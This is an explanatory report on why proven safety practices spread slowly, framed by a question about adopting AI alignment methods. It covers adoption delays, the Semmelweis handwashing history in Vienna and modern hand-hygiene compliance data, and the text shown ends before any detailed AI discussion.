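# Why Proven Safety Practices Spread Slowly, and What That Suggests for AI Alignment Methods

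## What does slow adoption of a proven safety practice mean?

A safety practice is a routine, device or rule meant to prevent harm, such as washing hands between patients or fitting a car with an airbag. Some of these practices took years or decades to come into ordinary use even though there was already evidence for them. In medicine, a research field called implementation science studies how to get tested practices into routine care. Slow adoption also matters for artificial intelligence. Researchers are developing alignment methods, techniques meant to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, but a method that works will protect people only if the companies training the most advanced models use it.

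Most of the history in this report comes from four cases, which differ in who had to change. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at a maternity clinic in Vienna, told the doctors and students there to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour. Each clinician had to change, and had to repeat the practice with every patient. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist, launched in 2008, requires the whole operating team to stop at three points in an operation and confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity. Anesthesiologists changed as a specialty. Harvard's teaching hospitals set minimum standards for monitoring patients under anesthesia in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national ones a year later. With airbags, manufacturers had to change. American regulators first proposed inflatable restraints in 1969, but the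 law did not require airbags in every new passenger car until the 1998 model year.

### Three delays

Calling the spread of a practice slow requires a starting point and an end point, and there are at least three periods that could be measured. The first runs from discovery to accepted proof, when somebody has noticed that the practice seems to help but others are not yet persuaded, perhaps rightly. The second runs from accepted proof to adoption, which is the decision by a person or organisation to use the practice. The third runs from adoption to reliable compliance, where compliance means the share of occasions on which people carry out the practice they have adopted.

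Eye examinations for people with diabetes were adopted slowly. Balas and Boren recount in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000) that a 1981 randomised trial linked early treatment to better outcomes, and that the American Diabetes Association issued guidelines in 1988. In the late 1990s, nearly a decade after the guidelines, only 38.4% of patients were getting the yearly examination.

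The delays have different causes. Better evidence can persuade a surgeon who doubts a practice, but it won't help a nurse who already believes in it and forgets on a busy night. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (2012) compares the path from research to patient benefit to a leaky pipe with seven steps. The clinician has to know of the research, accept it, pick the right patients, feel able to deliver the treatment and remember to do so, and then the patient has to agree to the treatment and keep to it. Small losses at each step add up, so if 80% of cases get through each one, about 21% get through all seven.

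The difference between adopting something and using it also matters outside medicine. In an essay on AI for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish adoption from diffusion, the wider social process by which adoption rises, and warn that counts of adopters can mislead. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

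### What counts as proof

How long the first delay lasts depends on what people accept as proof. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients on a ward die, the ward takes up a new practice, and the next year 40 of every 1,000 die. Comparing the two years is a before-and-after study, which has no separate group that did not change. It shows that deaths fell, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Deaths may already have been falling for years, which *How to study improvement interventions* treats as the main drawback of the design. Or the ward may have acted because it had just had a terrible year, and terrible years tend to be followed by ordinary ones whatever anybody does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (2019) gives the example of a service that coordinated care for older people. Its clients spent fewer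 days in hospital after joining, but they may well have joined just after a health crisis, when their hospital use was due to fall anyway.

A control group deals with part of this problem. If similar wards that changed nothing went from 50 deaths to 45 over the same period, we can credit the practice with only five of the ten fewer deaths. But the wards may differ in ways that affect the result. Researchers often match hospitals on size, location or teaching status, which may have little to do with how the practice works, and a hospital that volunteers for a safety programme probably has keener staff than one that does not.

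In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, wards or hospitals get the practice. If there are enough of them, the groups will tend to be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. *Measuring the Impacts of Water Safety Plans in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2018), on drinking-water programmes, gives this as the advantage over matching groups by hand. A difference in deaths then reflects either the practice or chance, and researchers can use the size of the trial to estimate how large a difference chance could produce. A trial cannot guarantee the same result elsewhere. Balas and Boren note that only 4% to 13% of patients who have coronary bypass surgery would have qualified for the trials that established its value.

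Weaker designs can still provide useful evidence. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's scale, which Balas and Boren reproduce, ranks uncontrolled experiments "with dramatic results" between randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. If deaths on the ward fell from 50 to five within a month, and rose again when staff abandoned the practice, a gradual trend would be a poor explanation. It would be a more plausible explanation for a fall from 50 to 40.

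### Efficacy and effectiveness

Efficacy is how well a practice works when people carry it out properly, as in a careful trial. Effectiveness is how well it works under ordinary conditions, including lapses. In *Tempering implementation optimism*, Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025) summarize efficacy as "can it work?" and effectiveness as "does it work in practice?"

Take the ward again, with 50 deaths per 1,000 patients and a practice that cuts deaths by 40% when staff carry it out. Full compliance would bring deaths down to 30. Now let staff carry it out for only half of the patients. The 500 who miss it have 25 deaths between them, as before, and the 500 who get it have 15, so the total is 40:

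effectiveness ≈ efficacy × compliance = 40% × 50% = 20%

Half compliance is a plausible assumption. Krachler, Norberg and colleagues (2026) cite adherence of about 50% for long-term treatments in *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't*, and infer that patients lose more of the possible benefit than they receive.

Multiplying efficacy by compliance gives the right effectiveness only if patients who miss the practice face the same risk as the rest. They often face a higher risk, because staff skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die. If the half of patients who missed the practice accounted for 40 of the 50 deaths, the practice could act only on the other ten and would prevent four. Its effectiveness would then be 8%, with the same efficacy and compliance.

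*The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* (2014) explains that a practice that works in ordinary conditions must be able to work in ideal ones, but the reverse is not true. A null result from ordinary conditions therefore leaves open whether the practice is useless or people did not follow it. Poor compliance also makes a real benefit harder to detect. With the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial needs roughly 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall from 50 deaths per 1,000 to 30. If poor compliance halves that benefit, so that deaths fall only to 40 per 1,000, the trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group, more than four times as many.

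Trials in ordinary hospitals can also make a practice look better than it is. Nilsen and colleagues point out that such trials often bring extra money, training and monitoring that end when the researchers leave, and that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a group of possible users. It usually starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows again, so a plot of the share who have adopted the practice over time is S-shaped. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who popularized the idea in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, grouped adopters by when they adopt, from "innovators" through early and late majorities to "laggards".

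The shape follows from a simple assumption, that people take up a practice after contact with those who already use it. Write F for the share who have adopted. New adoptions then depend on how many users there are to learn from and how many non-users are left to learn:

rate of adoption = k × F × (1 − F)

Here k stands for how persuasive each contact is. When 10% have adopted, the rate is 0.09k. At 50% it reaches its peak of 0.25k, and at 90% it is back to 0.09k because hardly anyone remains to convert. In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied sales of consumer goods, added a term for influence from outside the group, such as advertising:

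rate of adoption = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

In this version q does the work of k, and p is the pull on people who have met no user at all.

We should therefore expect a slow start even where nobody objects to the practice, and the early years of a curve are poor evidence of resistance. The model also assumes that many people decide separately. When a professional society sets a standard or a government sets a deadline, it decides for thousands at once, and the curve can look more like a step. The curve also measures only adoption, so a hospital whose staff skip the practice half the time still counts as a full adopter.

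### Where the 17 years come from

Writers on slow adoption in medicine often state that research takes 17 years to reach practice, usually citing Balas and Boren. Balas and Boren took nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack, and divided each one's rate of use at the time of their study by the years since its landmark trial. Use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a practice starting from zero would take 15.6 years to reach 50% use. They allotted 6.3 of those years to getting from publication into reviews and textbooks, and the other 9.3 to getting from there into use. The 17-year total also includes about 1.4 years for the steps before publication.

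Nine procedures are a small basis for that estimate. By the dates and rates in the paper's table, use of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks grew about one percentage point a year and cholesterol screening nearly six, which would mean waits of about 45 years and about eight. Averaging the nine waits instead of the nine rates gives roughly 20 years rather than 15.6. The assumption that adoption rises in a straight line from zero is also doubtful. Diabetic foot care had reached 20% five years after its trial, and if adoption follows an S-shaped curve, it is about to speed up at that point.

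The best-known criticism came from Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. They reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found few that measured the same thing. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others from publication to a guideline, and others from a patent to a product. Three separate sources arrived at 17 years, but they measured different things. A study of newborn care traced papers back through four generations of citations, a book on the drug industry measured the time from discovery to sale, and Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to use in practice. Theirs was the only study in the review that followed research all the way to use in practice.

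Morris and colleagues also object that Balas and Boren got their total by adding up studies of separate phases. One phase ranged from 6 to 13 years, so they say the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23. This correction looks too large, because the 9.3 years for the last phase came from subtraction, and a longer textbook phase would shorten it by the same amount. But their objection to adding up separate studies still holds.

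A later paper, *Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021), measured the delay more directly. It followed five cancer-prevention practices from landmark study to 50% uptake, which took 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15. The individual stages varied far more than the totals. Bowel cancer screening had a guideline three years after its trial, then took another 12 years to reach half of the people eligible. Doctors' advice to quit smoking passed 50% in 1992, four years before the first guideline recommending it. The totals also depend heavily on the starting date. Khan and colleagues date mammography from a 1971 trial report, which makes its wait 21 years; Balas and Boren used a 1982 report from the same trial, which would have made it ten. All five practices reached 50%, so the average leaves out any that never did.

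Researchers still repeat the 17-year figure despite criticism of it. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 recent articles citing Balas and Boren and found that 77 repeated the figure. They also ask how long the delay ought to be, and find little research on that question. Some delay is surely warranted. Morris and colleagues mention lidocaine, which doctors gave widely for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked.

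### What to ask of each case

There is no normal delay to compare the four cases against, so each has to be judged on its particulars. The first question is how strong the evidence would have looked to a reasonable person who had only what was then in print. Doctors who rejected a before-and-after study in 1850 and carmakers who rejected crash data in 1975 may not have been making the same mistake, or any mistake. The second is who lost money, time or standing by adopting the practice, and who gained. A patient who avoids an infection never learns of it, while the clinician notices every extra minute spent washing. When the burden and the benefit fall on different people, even good evidence may not change what anyone does. The third is what changed just before conduct did, which may have been new evidence, a cheaper device, a lawsuit, an insurer's premium or a law.

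## Did doctors reject handwashing or Semmelweis's theory of it?

Some doctors refused to wash their hands after Semmelweis found that it saved mothers' lives. But the Vienna hospital where he made the discovery seems to have kept up his precautions after he left, under a successor who spent years attacking his explanation of why they worked. The familiar story, in which his colleagues refused to wash and women went on dying for another generation, leaves this out.

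The disease was childbed (or puerperal) fever, a bacterial infection that women caught during or soon after giving birth. In the 1840s, doctors blamed it on bad air, the weather, overcrowding, fear and much else.

### Two clinics in one hospital

The Vienna General Hospital had two free maternity clinics. From October 1840 an imperial decree sent all the medical students to one and all the student midwives to the other, so this report calls them the doctors' clinic and the midwives' clinic. Semmelweis (1861) explains in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* that a woman's clinic depended on when she arrived. The clinics took turns admitting patients for 24 hours, changing over at four in the afternoon, except that the doctors' clinic kept admitting from Friday to Sunday. It therefore admitted patients on four days a week and the midwives' clinic on three.

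From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of the women in the doctors' clinic died, against 3.9% in the midwives' clinic. Women were assigned to a clinic by the day they arrived, so Irvine Loudon (2013), in a commentary for the James Lind Library, describes the arrangement as an accidental controlled trial. But Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, point out that Viennese women knew the reputation of the doctors' clinic and tried to arrive on the other days. Healthier women could probably manage this more easily, which would have left the doctors with frailer patients and made their clinic look more dangerous than it was. Transfers made it look less dangerous. When deaths were high, the doctors' clinic moved its sick women to the general hospital, which counted their deaths as its own. Semmelweis thought that 60 to 80 of the 255 women admitted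 in May 1841 had been transferred.

The authorities had already tried several remedies, including exchanging the two clinics' wards. The deaths moved with the doctors into the midwives' rooms, which is hard to explain by bad air in the building. Semmelweis had women deliver lying on their sides, as the midwives did. He also asked the priest to stop ringing his bell on the way to the dying, in case it was frightening the other patients. Neither change made any difference.

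Medical students, however, dissected corpses, including those of women who had died of childbed fever, and then examined women in labour. Student midwives did no dissections. In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. Semmelweis read the findings of Kolletschka's own autopsy and recognised the same inflamed organs he had seen in the dead mothers. He reasoned that if the disease was the same, the cause was too. The knife had carried "cadaverous particles" into Kolletschka's finger, and the examiners' hands must be carrying them into the mothers.

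Soap did not remove the smell of corpses from the hands, so Semmelweis assumed that it did not remove the particles either. From about the middle of May 1847 he required everyone to wash in a chlorine solution before examining patients, but at first only once, on entering the labour room. In October the staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, washed only with soap, and went on to examine the women in the next beds. Eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. After that he also required a chlorine wash between patients whenever an examination could have contaminated the hands.

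### What the numbers show

Sources differ on the death rate in the doctors' clinic in 1846, just before handwashing began. Semmelweis gives 459 deaths among 4,010 patients, or 11.4%. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) uses 13.69%. The higher rate matches Semmelweis's monthly figures, which also add up to 459 deaths but to only 3,352 births. It is unclear which total is right, but either way the rate was several times that of the midwives' clinic.

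The table gives deaths and patients from Semmelweis's yearly returns, with the percentages recalculated.

| Period | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46, before the washings | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1847, washings from mid-May | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848, first full year of washings | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |
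| 1849–53, Semmelweis leaves in March 1849 | 527 of 20,489 (2.6%) | 521 of 16,867 (3.1%) |
| 1854 | 400 of 4,393 (9.1%) | 210 of 3,396 (6.2%) |
| 1855–58 | 564 of 16,007 (3.5%) | 442 of 13,982 (3.2%) |

Between 1841–46 and 1848, the death rate in the doctors' clinic fell by 8.7 percentage points. The rate also fell by 2.5 points in the midwives' clinic, which did not use chlorine in 1848. Subtracting that leaves about six points to attribute to the washings, or more than 200 deaths prevented in 1848. Transfers of sick women do not explain the fall. Semmelweis reports that the doctors' clinic stopped them in June 1847, which should have raised its recorded deaths. Stang and colleagues calculate that for transfers to account for the improvement, the clinic would have had to move out another 360 dying women in 1848, which they consider unrealistic.

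The hospital's longer history also fits. By Loudon's figures, 1.3% of mothers died between 1784 and 1822, before the hospital began routine autopsies, and 5.3% died in the ten years after.

### What contemporaries could see

In December 1847 the evidence for the washings looked much weaker than it would once the 1848 figures were available. From June to December, with the washings in force, 56 of 1,841 women died (3.04%). The death rate had been about the same from January to March, before anyone washed in chlorine, when 27 of 928 died (2.9%). A sceptic with access to the clinic's books could fairly have questioned whether the chlorine had reduced deaths.

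Semmelweis answered that Franz Breit had held his post that winter, and that Breit and his students seldom went to the morgue. Semmelweis returned on 20 March and dissected nearly every morning, and 57 of 312 women (18.3%) died in April. Stang and colleagues compare this to stopping a suspect drug and then restarting it. This is good evidence, but it persuades only someone who knows who was dissecting in which months.

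Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, blame the early publicity for much of what followed. The dermatologist Ferdinand von Hebra, a friend of Semmelweis, announced the discovery in a Viennese medical journal in December 1847. According to the paper, he published the 3.04% figure, which invited comparison with the first five months of the year, and a misprint made that comparison look worse than it was.

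A table in Semmelweis's book misprints the number of births in February 1847 as 912, with six deaths. Every other month that spring had about 300 births, and the death rate printed beside the entry, 1.98%, is close to what 312 births would give. The yearly total also rules out 912, because that figure would bring births for 1847 to 3,975, and the clinic recorded only 3,490 patients. With 312 births in February, 120 of 1,534 women died from January to May, or 7.8%. The misprint raises the number of women to 2,134 and lowers the rate to 5.6%, which makes the fall to 3.04% look smaller.

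Lynøe and colleagues think the false 5.6% strengthened the doubts of Johann Klein, the professor who ran the clinic. That seems unlikely, because the table where they found the error appeared in 1861, five years after Klein died. Hebra's readers saw a large improvement, since his editorial compared 18% with 2.45%, as Kadar and Croft (2020) report in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*. He had taken the "before" figure from April and May 1847, two exceptionally bad months, so his comparison exaggerated the effect of the washings.

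Lynøe and colleagues also write that the 1848 results stayed unpublished until 1861. Semmelweis's own full account did not appear until then, but Kadar and Croft found the figures in print much earlier. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had visited the clinic, published them in a French journal in April 1849, reporting 45 deaths and a death rate of 1.27%. By January 1852 an American journal had published *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a summary that described the use of chlorine and a nail brush and reported a fall in mortality from between 10% and 15% to 1%.

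### The objections of Levy and Klein

Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected mainly that the matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill anyone and that the fall in deaths could be due to chance.

Kolletschka's death already counted against the first of these, since the tip of a knife carries very little material. But Semmelweis could not explain how so little could do so much harm, because nobody had yet shown that bacteria, which multiply in the body, caused the disease.

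The objection about chance was a good one in 1847. Death rates in the doctors' clinic varied widely from month to month, and in 1841 they ranged from under 1% to over 22%. Klein made the same objection, as did a Paris journal's editors in 1850 when commenting on Wieger's article. The editors accepted that deaths had fallen after the washings began, but not that the washings were the cause, given the "capricious and singular fluctuations" of childbed fever.

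By 1850, though, the editors had Wieger's figures, and chance was no longer a good explanation. Between January 1841 and May 1847, the monthly death rate in the doctors' clinic never stayed below 4% for more than three months in a row. It then stayed below 4% for all fifteen months from December 1847 to February 1849. The rate for 1848 was the hospital's lowest since 1822, the last year before routine autopsies. The remaining question was whether the chlorine had caused the drop.

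Josef Skoda, a professor who supported Semmelweis, persuaded the medical faculty to set up a commission to gather better evidence. It would tabulate deaths month by month against the names of the assistants and students on duty. Together with the autopsy records, this would have shown whether deaths rose and fell with dissection. The faculty left Klein off the commission, Klein protested, and the ministry stopped it from starting work. Semmelweis then experimented on rabbits instead. He treated nine with infected matter after they had given birth, and seven showed changes like those in the dead mothers. The physiologist Ernst Brücke ran a second series the next summer, got ambiguous results, and advised Semmelweis to go back to the clinical trial. By then Semmelweis no longer had a clinic, because Klein had declined to renew his post in March 1849.

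### Vienna after Semmelweis

Carl Braun took over the post and held it until 1853. Semmelweis later wrote that Braun had abandoned the washings, and historians long believed him. K. Codell Carter, who translated Semmelweis's book in 1983, described Braun in a footnote as careless about prevention. In 2017 Carter and Pablo Jadraque examined the deaths and came to a different view.

Jadraque and Carter calculated that 66 more women died under Braun from April 1849 to December 1853, or about 13 a year, than expected at Semmelweis's average death rate of about 2.2%. Had the clinic returned to its 1846 death rate of 13.69%, the excess would have been about 2,208, or about 1,800 using the lower figure of 11.4% for that year. The death rate in Braun's best twelve months, 1.18%, was slightly lower than in Semmelweis's best year.

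Braun's own writings support this reading. In an 1855 textbook, he listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever and put "cadaverous infection" twenty-eighth, but gave it nearly a third of the discussion. He accepted that chlorine could help against this one cause, but warned against trusting it blindly and wanted to bar any student who had touched a corpse that day from examining women. He also claimed to have enforced the washings strictly in both clinics. The low death rate shows that someone was keeping infected matter away from the patients, but not whether chlorine, Braun's rule about corpses, or the ventilation he installed contributed most.

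In 1854 the death rate in the doctors' clinic reached 9.1%, close to its average before the washings, and Lynøe and colleagues conclude that the clinic had continued the routine only half-heartedly. Jadraque and Carter's figures stop at the end of 1853, so they exclude this epidemic. But the epidemic is weak evidence about Carl Braun's record, because his brother Gustav had replaced him by then. It also struck the midwives' clinic, where 6.2% died. Before the washings, about six more women in every hundred died in the doctors' clinic than in the midwives' clinic. In 1854 the gap was about three, and over the next four years it almost disappeared. Staff may well have grown lax, as Semmelweis suspected, but the doctors' clinic did not go back to being far deadlier year after year.

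The practice did less well elsewhere. About ten years after his original criticism, Levy wrote to Semmelweis that his own staff in Copenhagen seldom did autopsies and avoided examining women in labour on days when they did, but hardly ever used chlorine (letter printed in Sinclair, *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, 1909). Loudon judges that Semmelweis had very little effect on how obstetricians worked in his lifetime. Lynøe and colleagues say that many European clinics adopted the washings but rejected the theory. Nobody seems to have counted how many clinics did so, so the question is open for most of Europe.

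### Why they resisted him

Semmelweis came to insist that every case of childbed fever had the same cause, decaying organic matter, and by 1861 he had made this the definition of the disease. Jadraque and Carter argue that his contemporaries found this close to nonsense. Doctors at the time defined diseases by their symptoms and expected each to have many causes. One early critic complained that Semmelweis had solved the problem with a verbal trick, since a fever with any other cause would no longer count as childbed fever. This best explains why Braun, who listed thirty causes, could use chlorine against the twenty-eighth and still think that Semmelweis was badly wrong about the other twenty-nine.

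Faculty politics explain more about Klein. The historian Erna Lesky showed in 1964 that younger professors, including Skoda, were using Semmelweis's results to embarrass Klein and the older generation. This was around the revolutions of 1848, when Hungarians rose against the Habsburgs. Klein was close to the court, and Semmelweis thought of himself as Hungarian. Politics may be enough to explain why Semmelweis lost his post, but it can't explain the doubts of a professor in Copenhagen or an editor in Paris.

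Semmelweis's poor publication record mattered less than is often claimed. He waited thirteen years to write his book, which was long, repetitive and abusive, and publishing earlier would surely have helped. But doctors in Paris had the good figures by 1850 and rejected them anyway. The timing also weakens the idea that his arrogance caused the rejection. *Ignaz Semmelweis* (Schreiner, 2020) quotes open letters in which he called colleagues murderers and one professor a "medical Nero", but he published these only in the early 1860s. People who knew him in Vienna remembered him as genial.

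Guilt and rank are harder to judge as motives, because few people would put either in writing. A doctor who accepted the theory had to accept that he had killed patients, and Klein would have had more deaths to answer for than most, since routine autopsies began when he took over in 1823. Semmelweis says that people obstructed his efforts to publish the older records because they saw them as grounds for a personal attack. Schreiner adds that established physicians resented hearing from a young foreign assistant that their hands were dirty. But guilt did not always lead doctors to reject the theory. Gustav Michaelis, who ran the maternity hospital in Kiel, accepted it, concluded that he had caused many deaths, including his cousin's, and killed himself in 1848.

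The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, rejects the assumption behind most of these accounts. She argues that Semmelweis was not as good a reasoner as philosophers have thought, so the rejection of his views is not very puzzling. Kadar and Croft dispute her suggestion that he lost credibility by announcing one "only cause" after another. They find that he never published the supposed earlier versions of his theory, and that even Hebra's first editorial mentioned sources other than corpses.

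She has a point about the reasoning. In 1842 the midwives' clinic lost 7.6% of its patients although its students did no autopsies, so corpses could not have been the only cause. Semmelweis widened his theory to include living patients, then air, then matter from the mother's own body, and each addition made it harder to refute. He was also careless with figures. He wrote in his book that the death rate for the last seven months of 1847 was below that of the midwives' clinic, but by his own totals it was about three times as high. None of this weakens the comparison for 1848. He had good evidence that the washings worked, but much weaker evidence that he had found the only cause of the disease.

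Jadraque and Carter think they have ruled out doubts about whether the washings worked, but Kadar and Croft have found Klein and the Paris editors expressing those doubts. Both can be right, because a doctor who doubted the proof could still see that washing would do little harm. Murphy (1851) argued in *Treatment of Puerperal Fever* that precautions would do no harm if the fever was not contagious, but that neglecting them would do great harm if it was. The evidence favours different answers for Vienna and abroad. In Vienna, the quarrel was mainly over the theory and who ran the faculty, and the precautions continued. Abroad, many doctors had reasonable doubts in 1848 and weaker ones by 1850, and some never took up the washings at all.

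### How disinfection became normal

Leading Austrian obstetricians were still arguing about the cause of childbed fever in the mid-1870s, according to *Antiseptics leave the Clinic*, a history of midwifery training. By then Braun had shortened his list of thirty causes, but he still believed in ventilation.

Bacteriology and surgery together changed this. *Louis Pasteur: Between Myth and Reality* recounts that two Strasbourg doctors, Léon Coze and Victor Feltz, found bacteria in the blood of a woman who had died of childbed fever in 1869, and that Louis Pasteur reported germs in another patient in 1879. Meanwhile, the British surgeon Joseph Lister had made antisepsis, the use of chemicals such as carbolic acid to kill germs, respectable in surgery. Loudon stresses that obstetricians took antisepsis from Lister, who had not heard of Semmelweis until long after his own method was established.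 Their practice was very close to the Vienna routine. *Antisepsis in Midwifery* (1879) describes a midwives' school whose staff washed their hands in carbolic acid before and after every internal examination. The discovery of bacteria also gave obstetricians an explanation for Levy's puzzle about tiny quantities.

Maternity hospitals widely adopted antisepsis in the 1880s, and their death rates fell within a few years. At the New York Maternity Hospital, an average of 4.17% of patients died over the nine years before it introduced antiseptics in October 1883. That average is a fairer baseline than the last month before the change, when 20% died. From 1884 to 1888, the death rate was 1.01% across 2,371 deliveries, including 0.25% from infection. McRae, who reported these figures in *Antiseptic Midwifery* (1889), no longer thought the need for antiseptics was worth debating.

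When the obstetrician Clement Godson took office at the City of London Lying-in Hospital, one woman in 19 was dying there. The hospital closed, then cleaned, repainted and refurnished the wards and rebuilt the drains, but *Antiseptics in Lying-In Hospitals* (1897) reports that infection persisted until the staff used antiseptics. By 1894 the hospital claimed one death in 1,200 deliveries, though it did so in an appeal for money, *Lying-In* (1894). The proceedings of the *Chicago Medical Society* (1889) report no deaths from childbed fever in 785 labours in 1883 at a Paris pavilion run by the obstetrician Stéphane Tarnier. But *Successful Midwifery* (1884) says Tarnier also gave every patient a separate room and burned the bedding after each one, so the result can't be credited to disinfection alone.

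These were also before-and-after comparisons, and they were weaker than the Vienna one Klein had rejected because they lacked a second clinic for comparison. But they came from several cities at once, and they agreed with a theory that most doctors now accepted. Outside the hospitals the change took longer. In 1871 Florence Nightingale had asked whether maternity hospitals were so deadly that they ought to close. *The Prevention of Puerperal Fever* (1895) quotes her question and then complains that doctors' care of women in childbirth was still far behind what the profession knew.

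## Why do clinicians still skip hand hygiene, and what raises the rate?

Almost every clinician now accepts that unwashed hands spread infection, which many of Semmelweis's colleagues did not. Hospitals adopted hand hygiene, meaning washing with soap and water or rubbing with alcohol, generations ago. Yet doctors and nurses in rich countries still skip it about half the times it is needed. The remaining problem is mainly the delay between adoption and reliable compliance, which has now lasted more than a century.

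### How often clinicians clean their hands

Anyone measuring compliance has to define when staff should clean their hands. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five "moments": before touching a patient, before a sterile procedure, after exposure to body fluids, after touching a patient and after touching the patient's surroundings. An observer on the ward usually counts these moments and records how often staff clean their hands.

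The latest pooled rates come from *Hand hygiene compliance by direct observation in physicians and nurses* (2022), a review of 105 studies in high-income countries. Nurses complied on 52% of occasions and doctors on 45%, but results varied greatly between studies, and most of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

Compliance rates in studies published since then vary just as much. Observers recorded 75% compliance at a large hospital in *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers* (2026), but only 25% on the general wards in *Effectiveness of infection control measures informed by a modified Blue-Carba test* (2025). Zand, Sanaei and colleagues used hidden observers in nine Iranian intensive care units in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* (2025). *Compliance and Performance of Hand Hygiene in Dutch General Practice Offices* (2025) measured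 compliance with electronic dispensers. The general practitioners estimated their own compliance at 80%, but the dispensers recorded 38%.

| Setting | Method | All staff | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | Observers | 75% | 73% | 82% |
| Intensive care, Iran | Hidden observers | 60% | 67% | 64% |
| General practice, Netherlands, before COVID-19 | Electronic dispensers | 41% | 38% | 43% |
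| General wards | Observers | 25% | 34% | 28% |

Support staff often do worse than either profession. At the large hospital they managed 39%.

### What happens when nobody is watching

Many of the observed rates are probably too high, because people clean their hands more when they can see an auditor. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) measured this in two units of a teaching hospital, where an electronic system logged every use of soap and hand rub and tracked the auditors. Dispensers within sight of an auditor were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for those out of sight at the same time. Use rose only after the auditor arrived, so the difference is unlikely to be due to auditors picking busy moments. Use inside patients' rooms did not change significantly.

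Australian public hospitals have to report hand hygiene rates from human audits. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* (2018) compared these audits with automated counts on two wards of one hospital. On the medical ward, the auditors' figure was 55 percentage points higher in 2014 and 64 points higher in 2015, or about three times the automated one. This implies that auditors reported roughly 85% to 95% compliance where the automated system recorded about 30%. Some of the gap may be sensor error, since sensors cannot easily detect whether a nurse who entered a room touched anybody. But the auditors saw an average of only 255 occasions for hand hygiene a quarter, while the automated system logged about 147,000.

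A hospital can't correct for the effect of being watched by subtracting a standard amount. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) found in *Out of sight, out of mind* that the effect was short-lived on inpatient wards and varied with time and the auditor's location. Zand and colleagues found no effect, with compliance at 58% under open observation and 60% under hidden observation. They suggest that intensive care staff are used to being watched, or that the staff spotted the hidden observers. The gap between nurses and doctors does seem real, since in the better studies in the 2022 review it was seven points whether or not staff knew about the observer.

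### Why staff skip it

Time is the most obvious reason. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* cites an estimate from the US Centers for Disease Control that a nurse may have up to 100 occasions for hand hygiene in a 12-hour shift. The usual recommendation for soap and water was 40 to 60 seconds a wash, so full compliance would take:

100 × 40 seconds ≈ 67 minutes

100 × 60 seconds = 100 minutes

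Washing with soap and water 100 times would take a nurse 9% to 14% of the shift, without counting the walk to the sink. On a ward with ten nurses, that is 11 to 17 hours of work, or roughly one extra nurse. A hospital that demands full compliance with soap and water without hiring that nurse is asking staff to drop something else. One hundred occasions is the top of the range, but even 50 would take each nurse at least half an hour.

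Fatigue seems to matter too. The same article describes a study of more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals, who cleaned their hands on entering a room 43% of the time at the start of a 12-hour shift and 35% at the end.

But compliance also depends heavily on the occasion, which lack of time cannot explain. Zand and colleagues' hidden observers recorded 42% compliance before staff touched a patient and 86% after contact with body fluids. At the large hospital in the 2026 study, the figures were 50% and 85%. Staff had the same training and dispensers on both occasions. Zand and colleagues infer that staff put protecting themselves ahead of protecting patients. That is probably part of the explanation, but compliance was also fairly high before sterile procedures, at 67% and 80% in the two studies, even though cleaning hands then mainly protects the patient. A sterile procedure has a routine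 that may prompt staff to clean their hands, while walking up to a bed has none.

Staff also get almost no feedback from the harm itself, so a nurse could skip hand hygiene for months without learning that it had hurt anyone. According to WHO's *Hand hygiene* page, about seven in every 100 acute-care patients in high-income countries acquire an infection during their care. Zand and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of such infections spread on staff's hands, which would be between one and three of those 100 patients. If each patient's stay involved 50 occasions for hand hygiene and staff missed half of them, there would be about 900 to 1,800 missed occasions for each infection spread this way. The infection would also appear days later, in a patient whom many people had touched.

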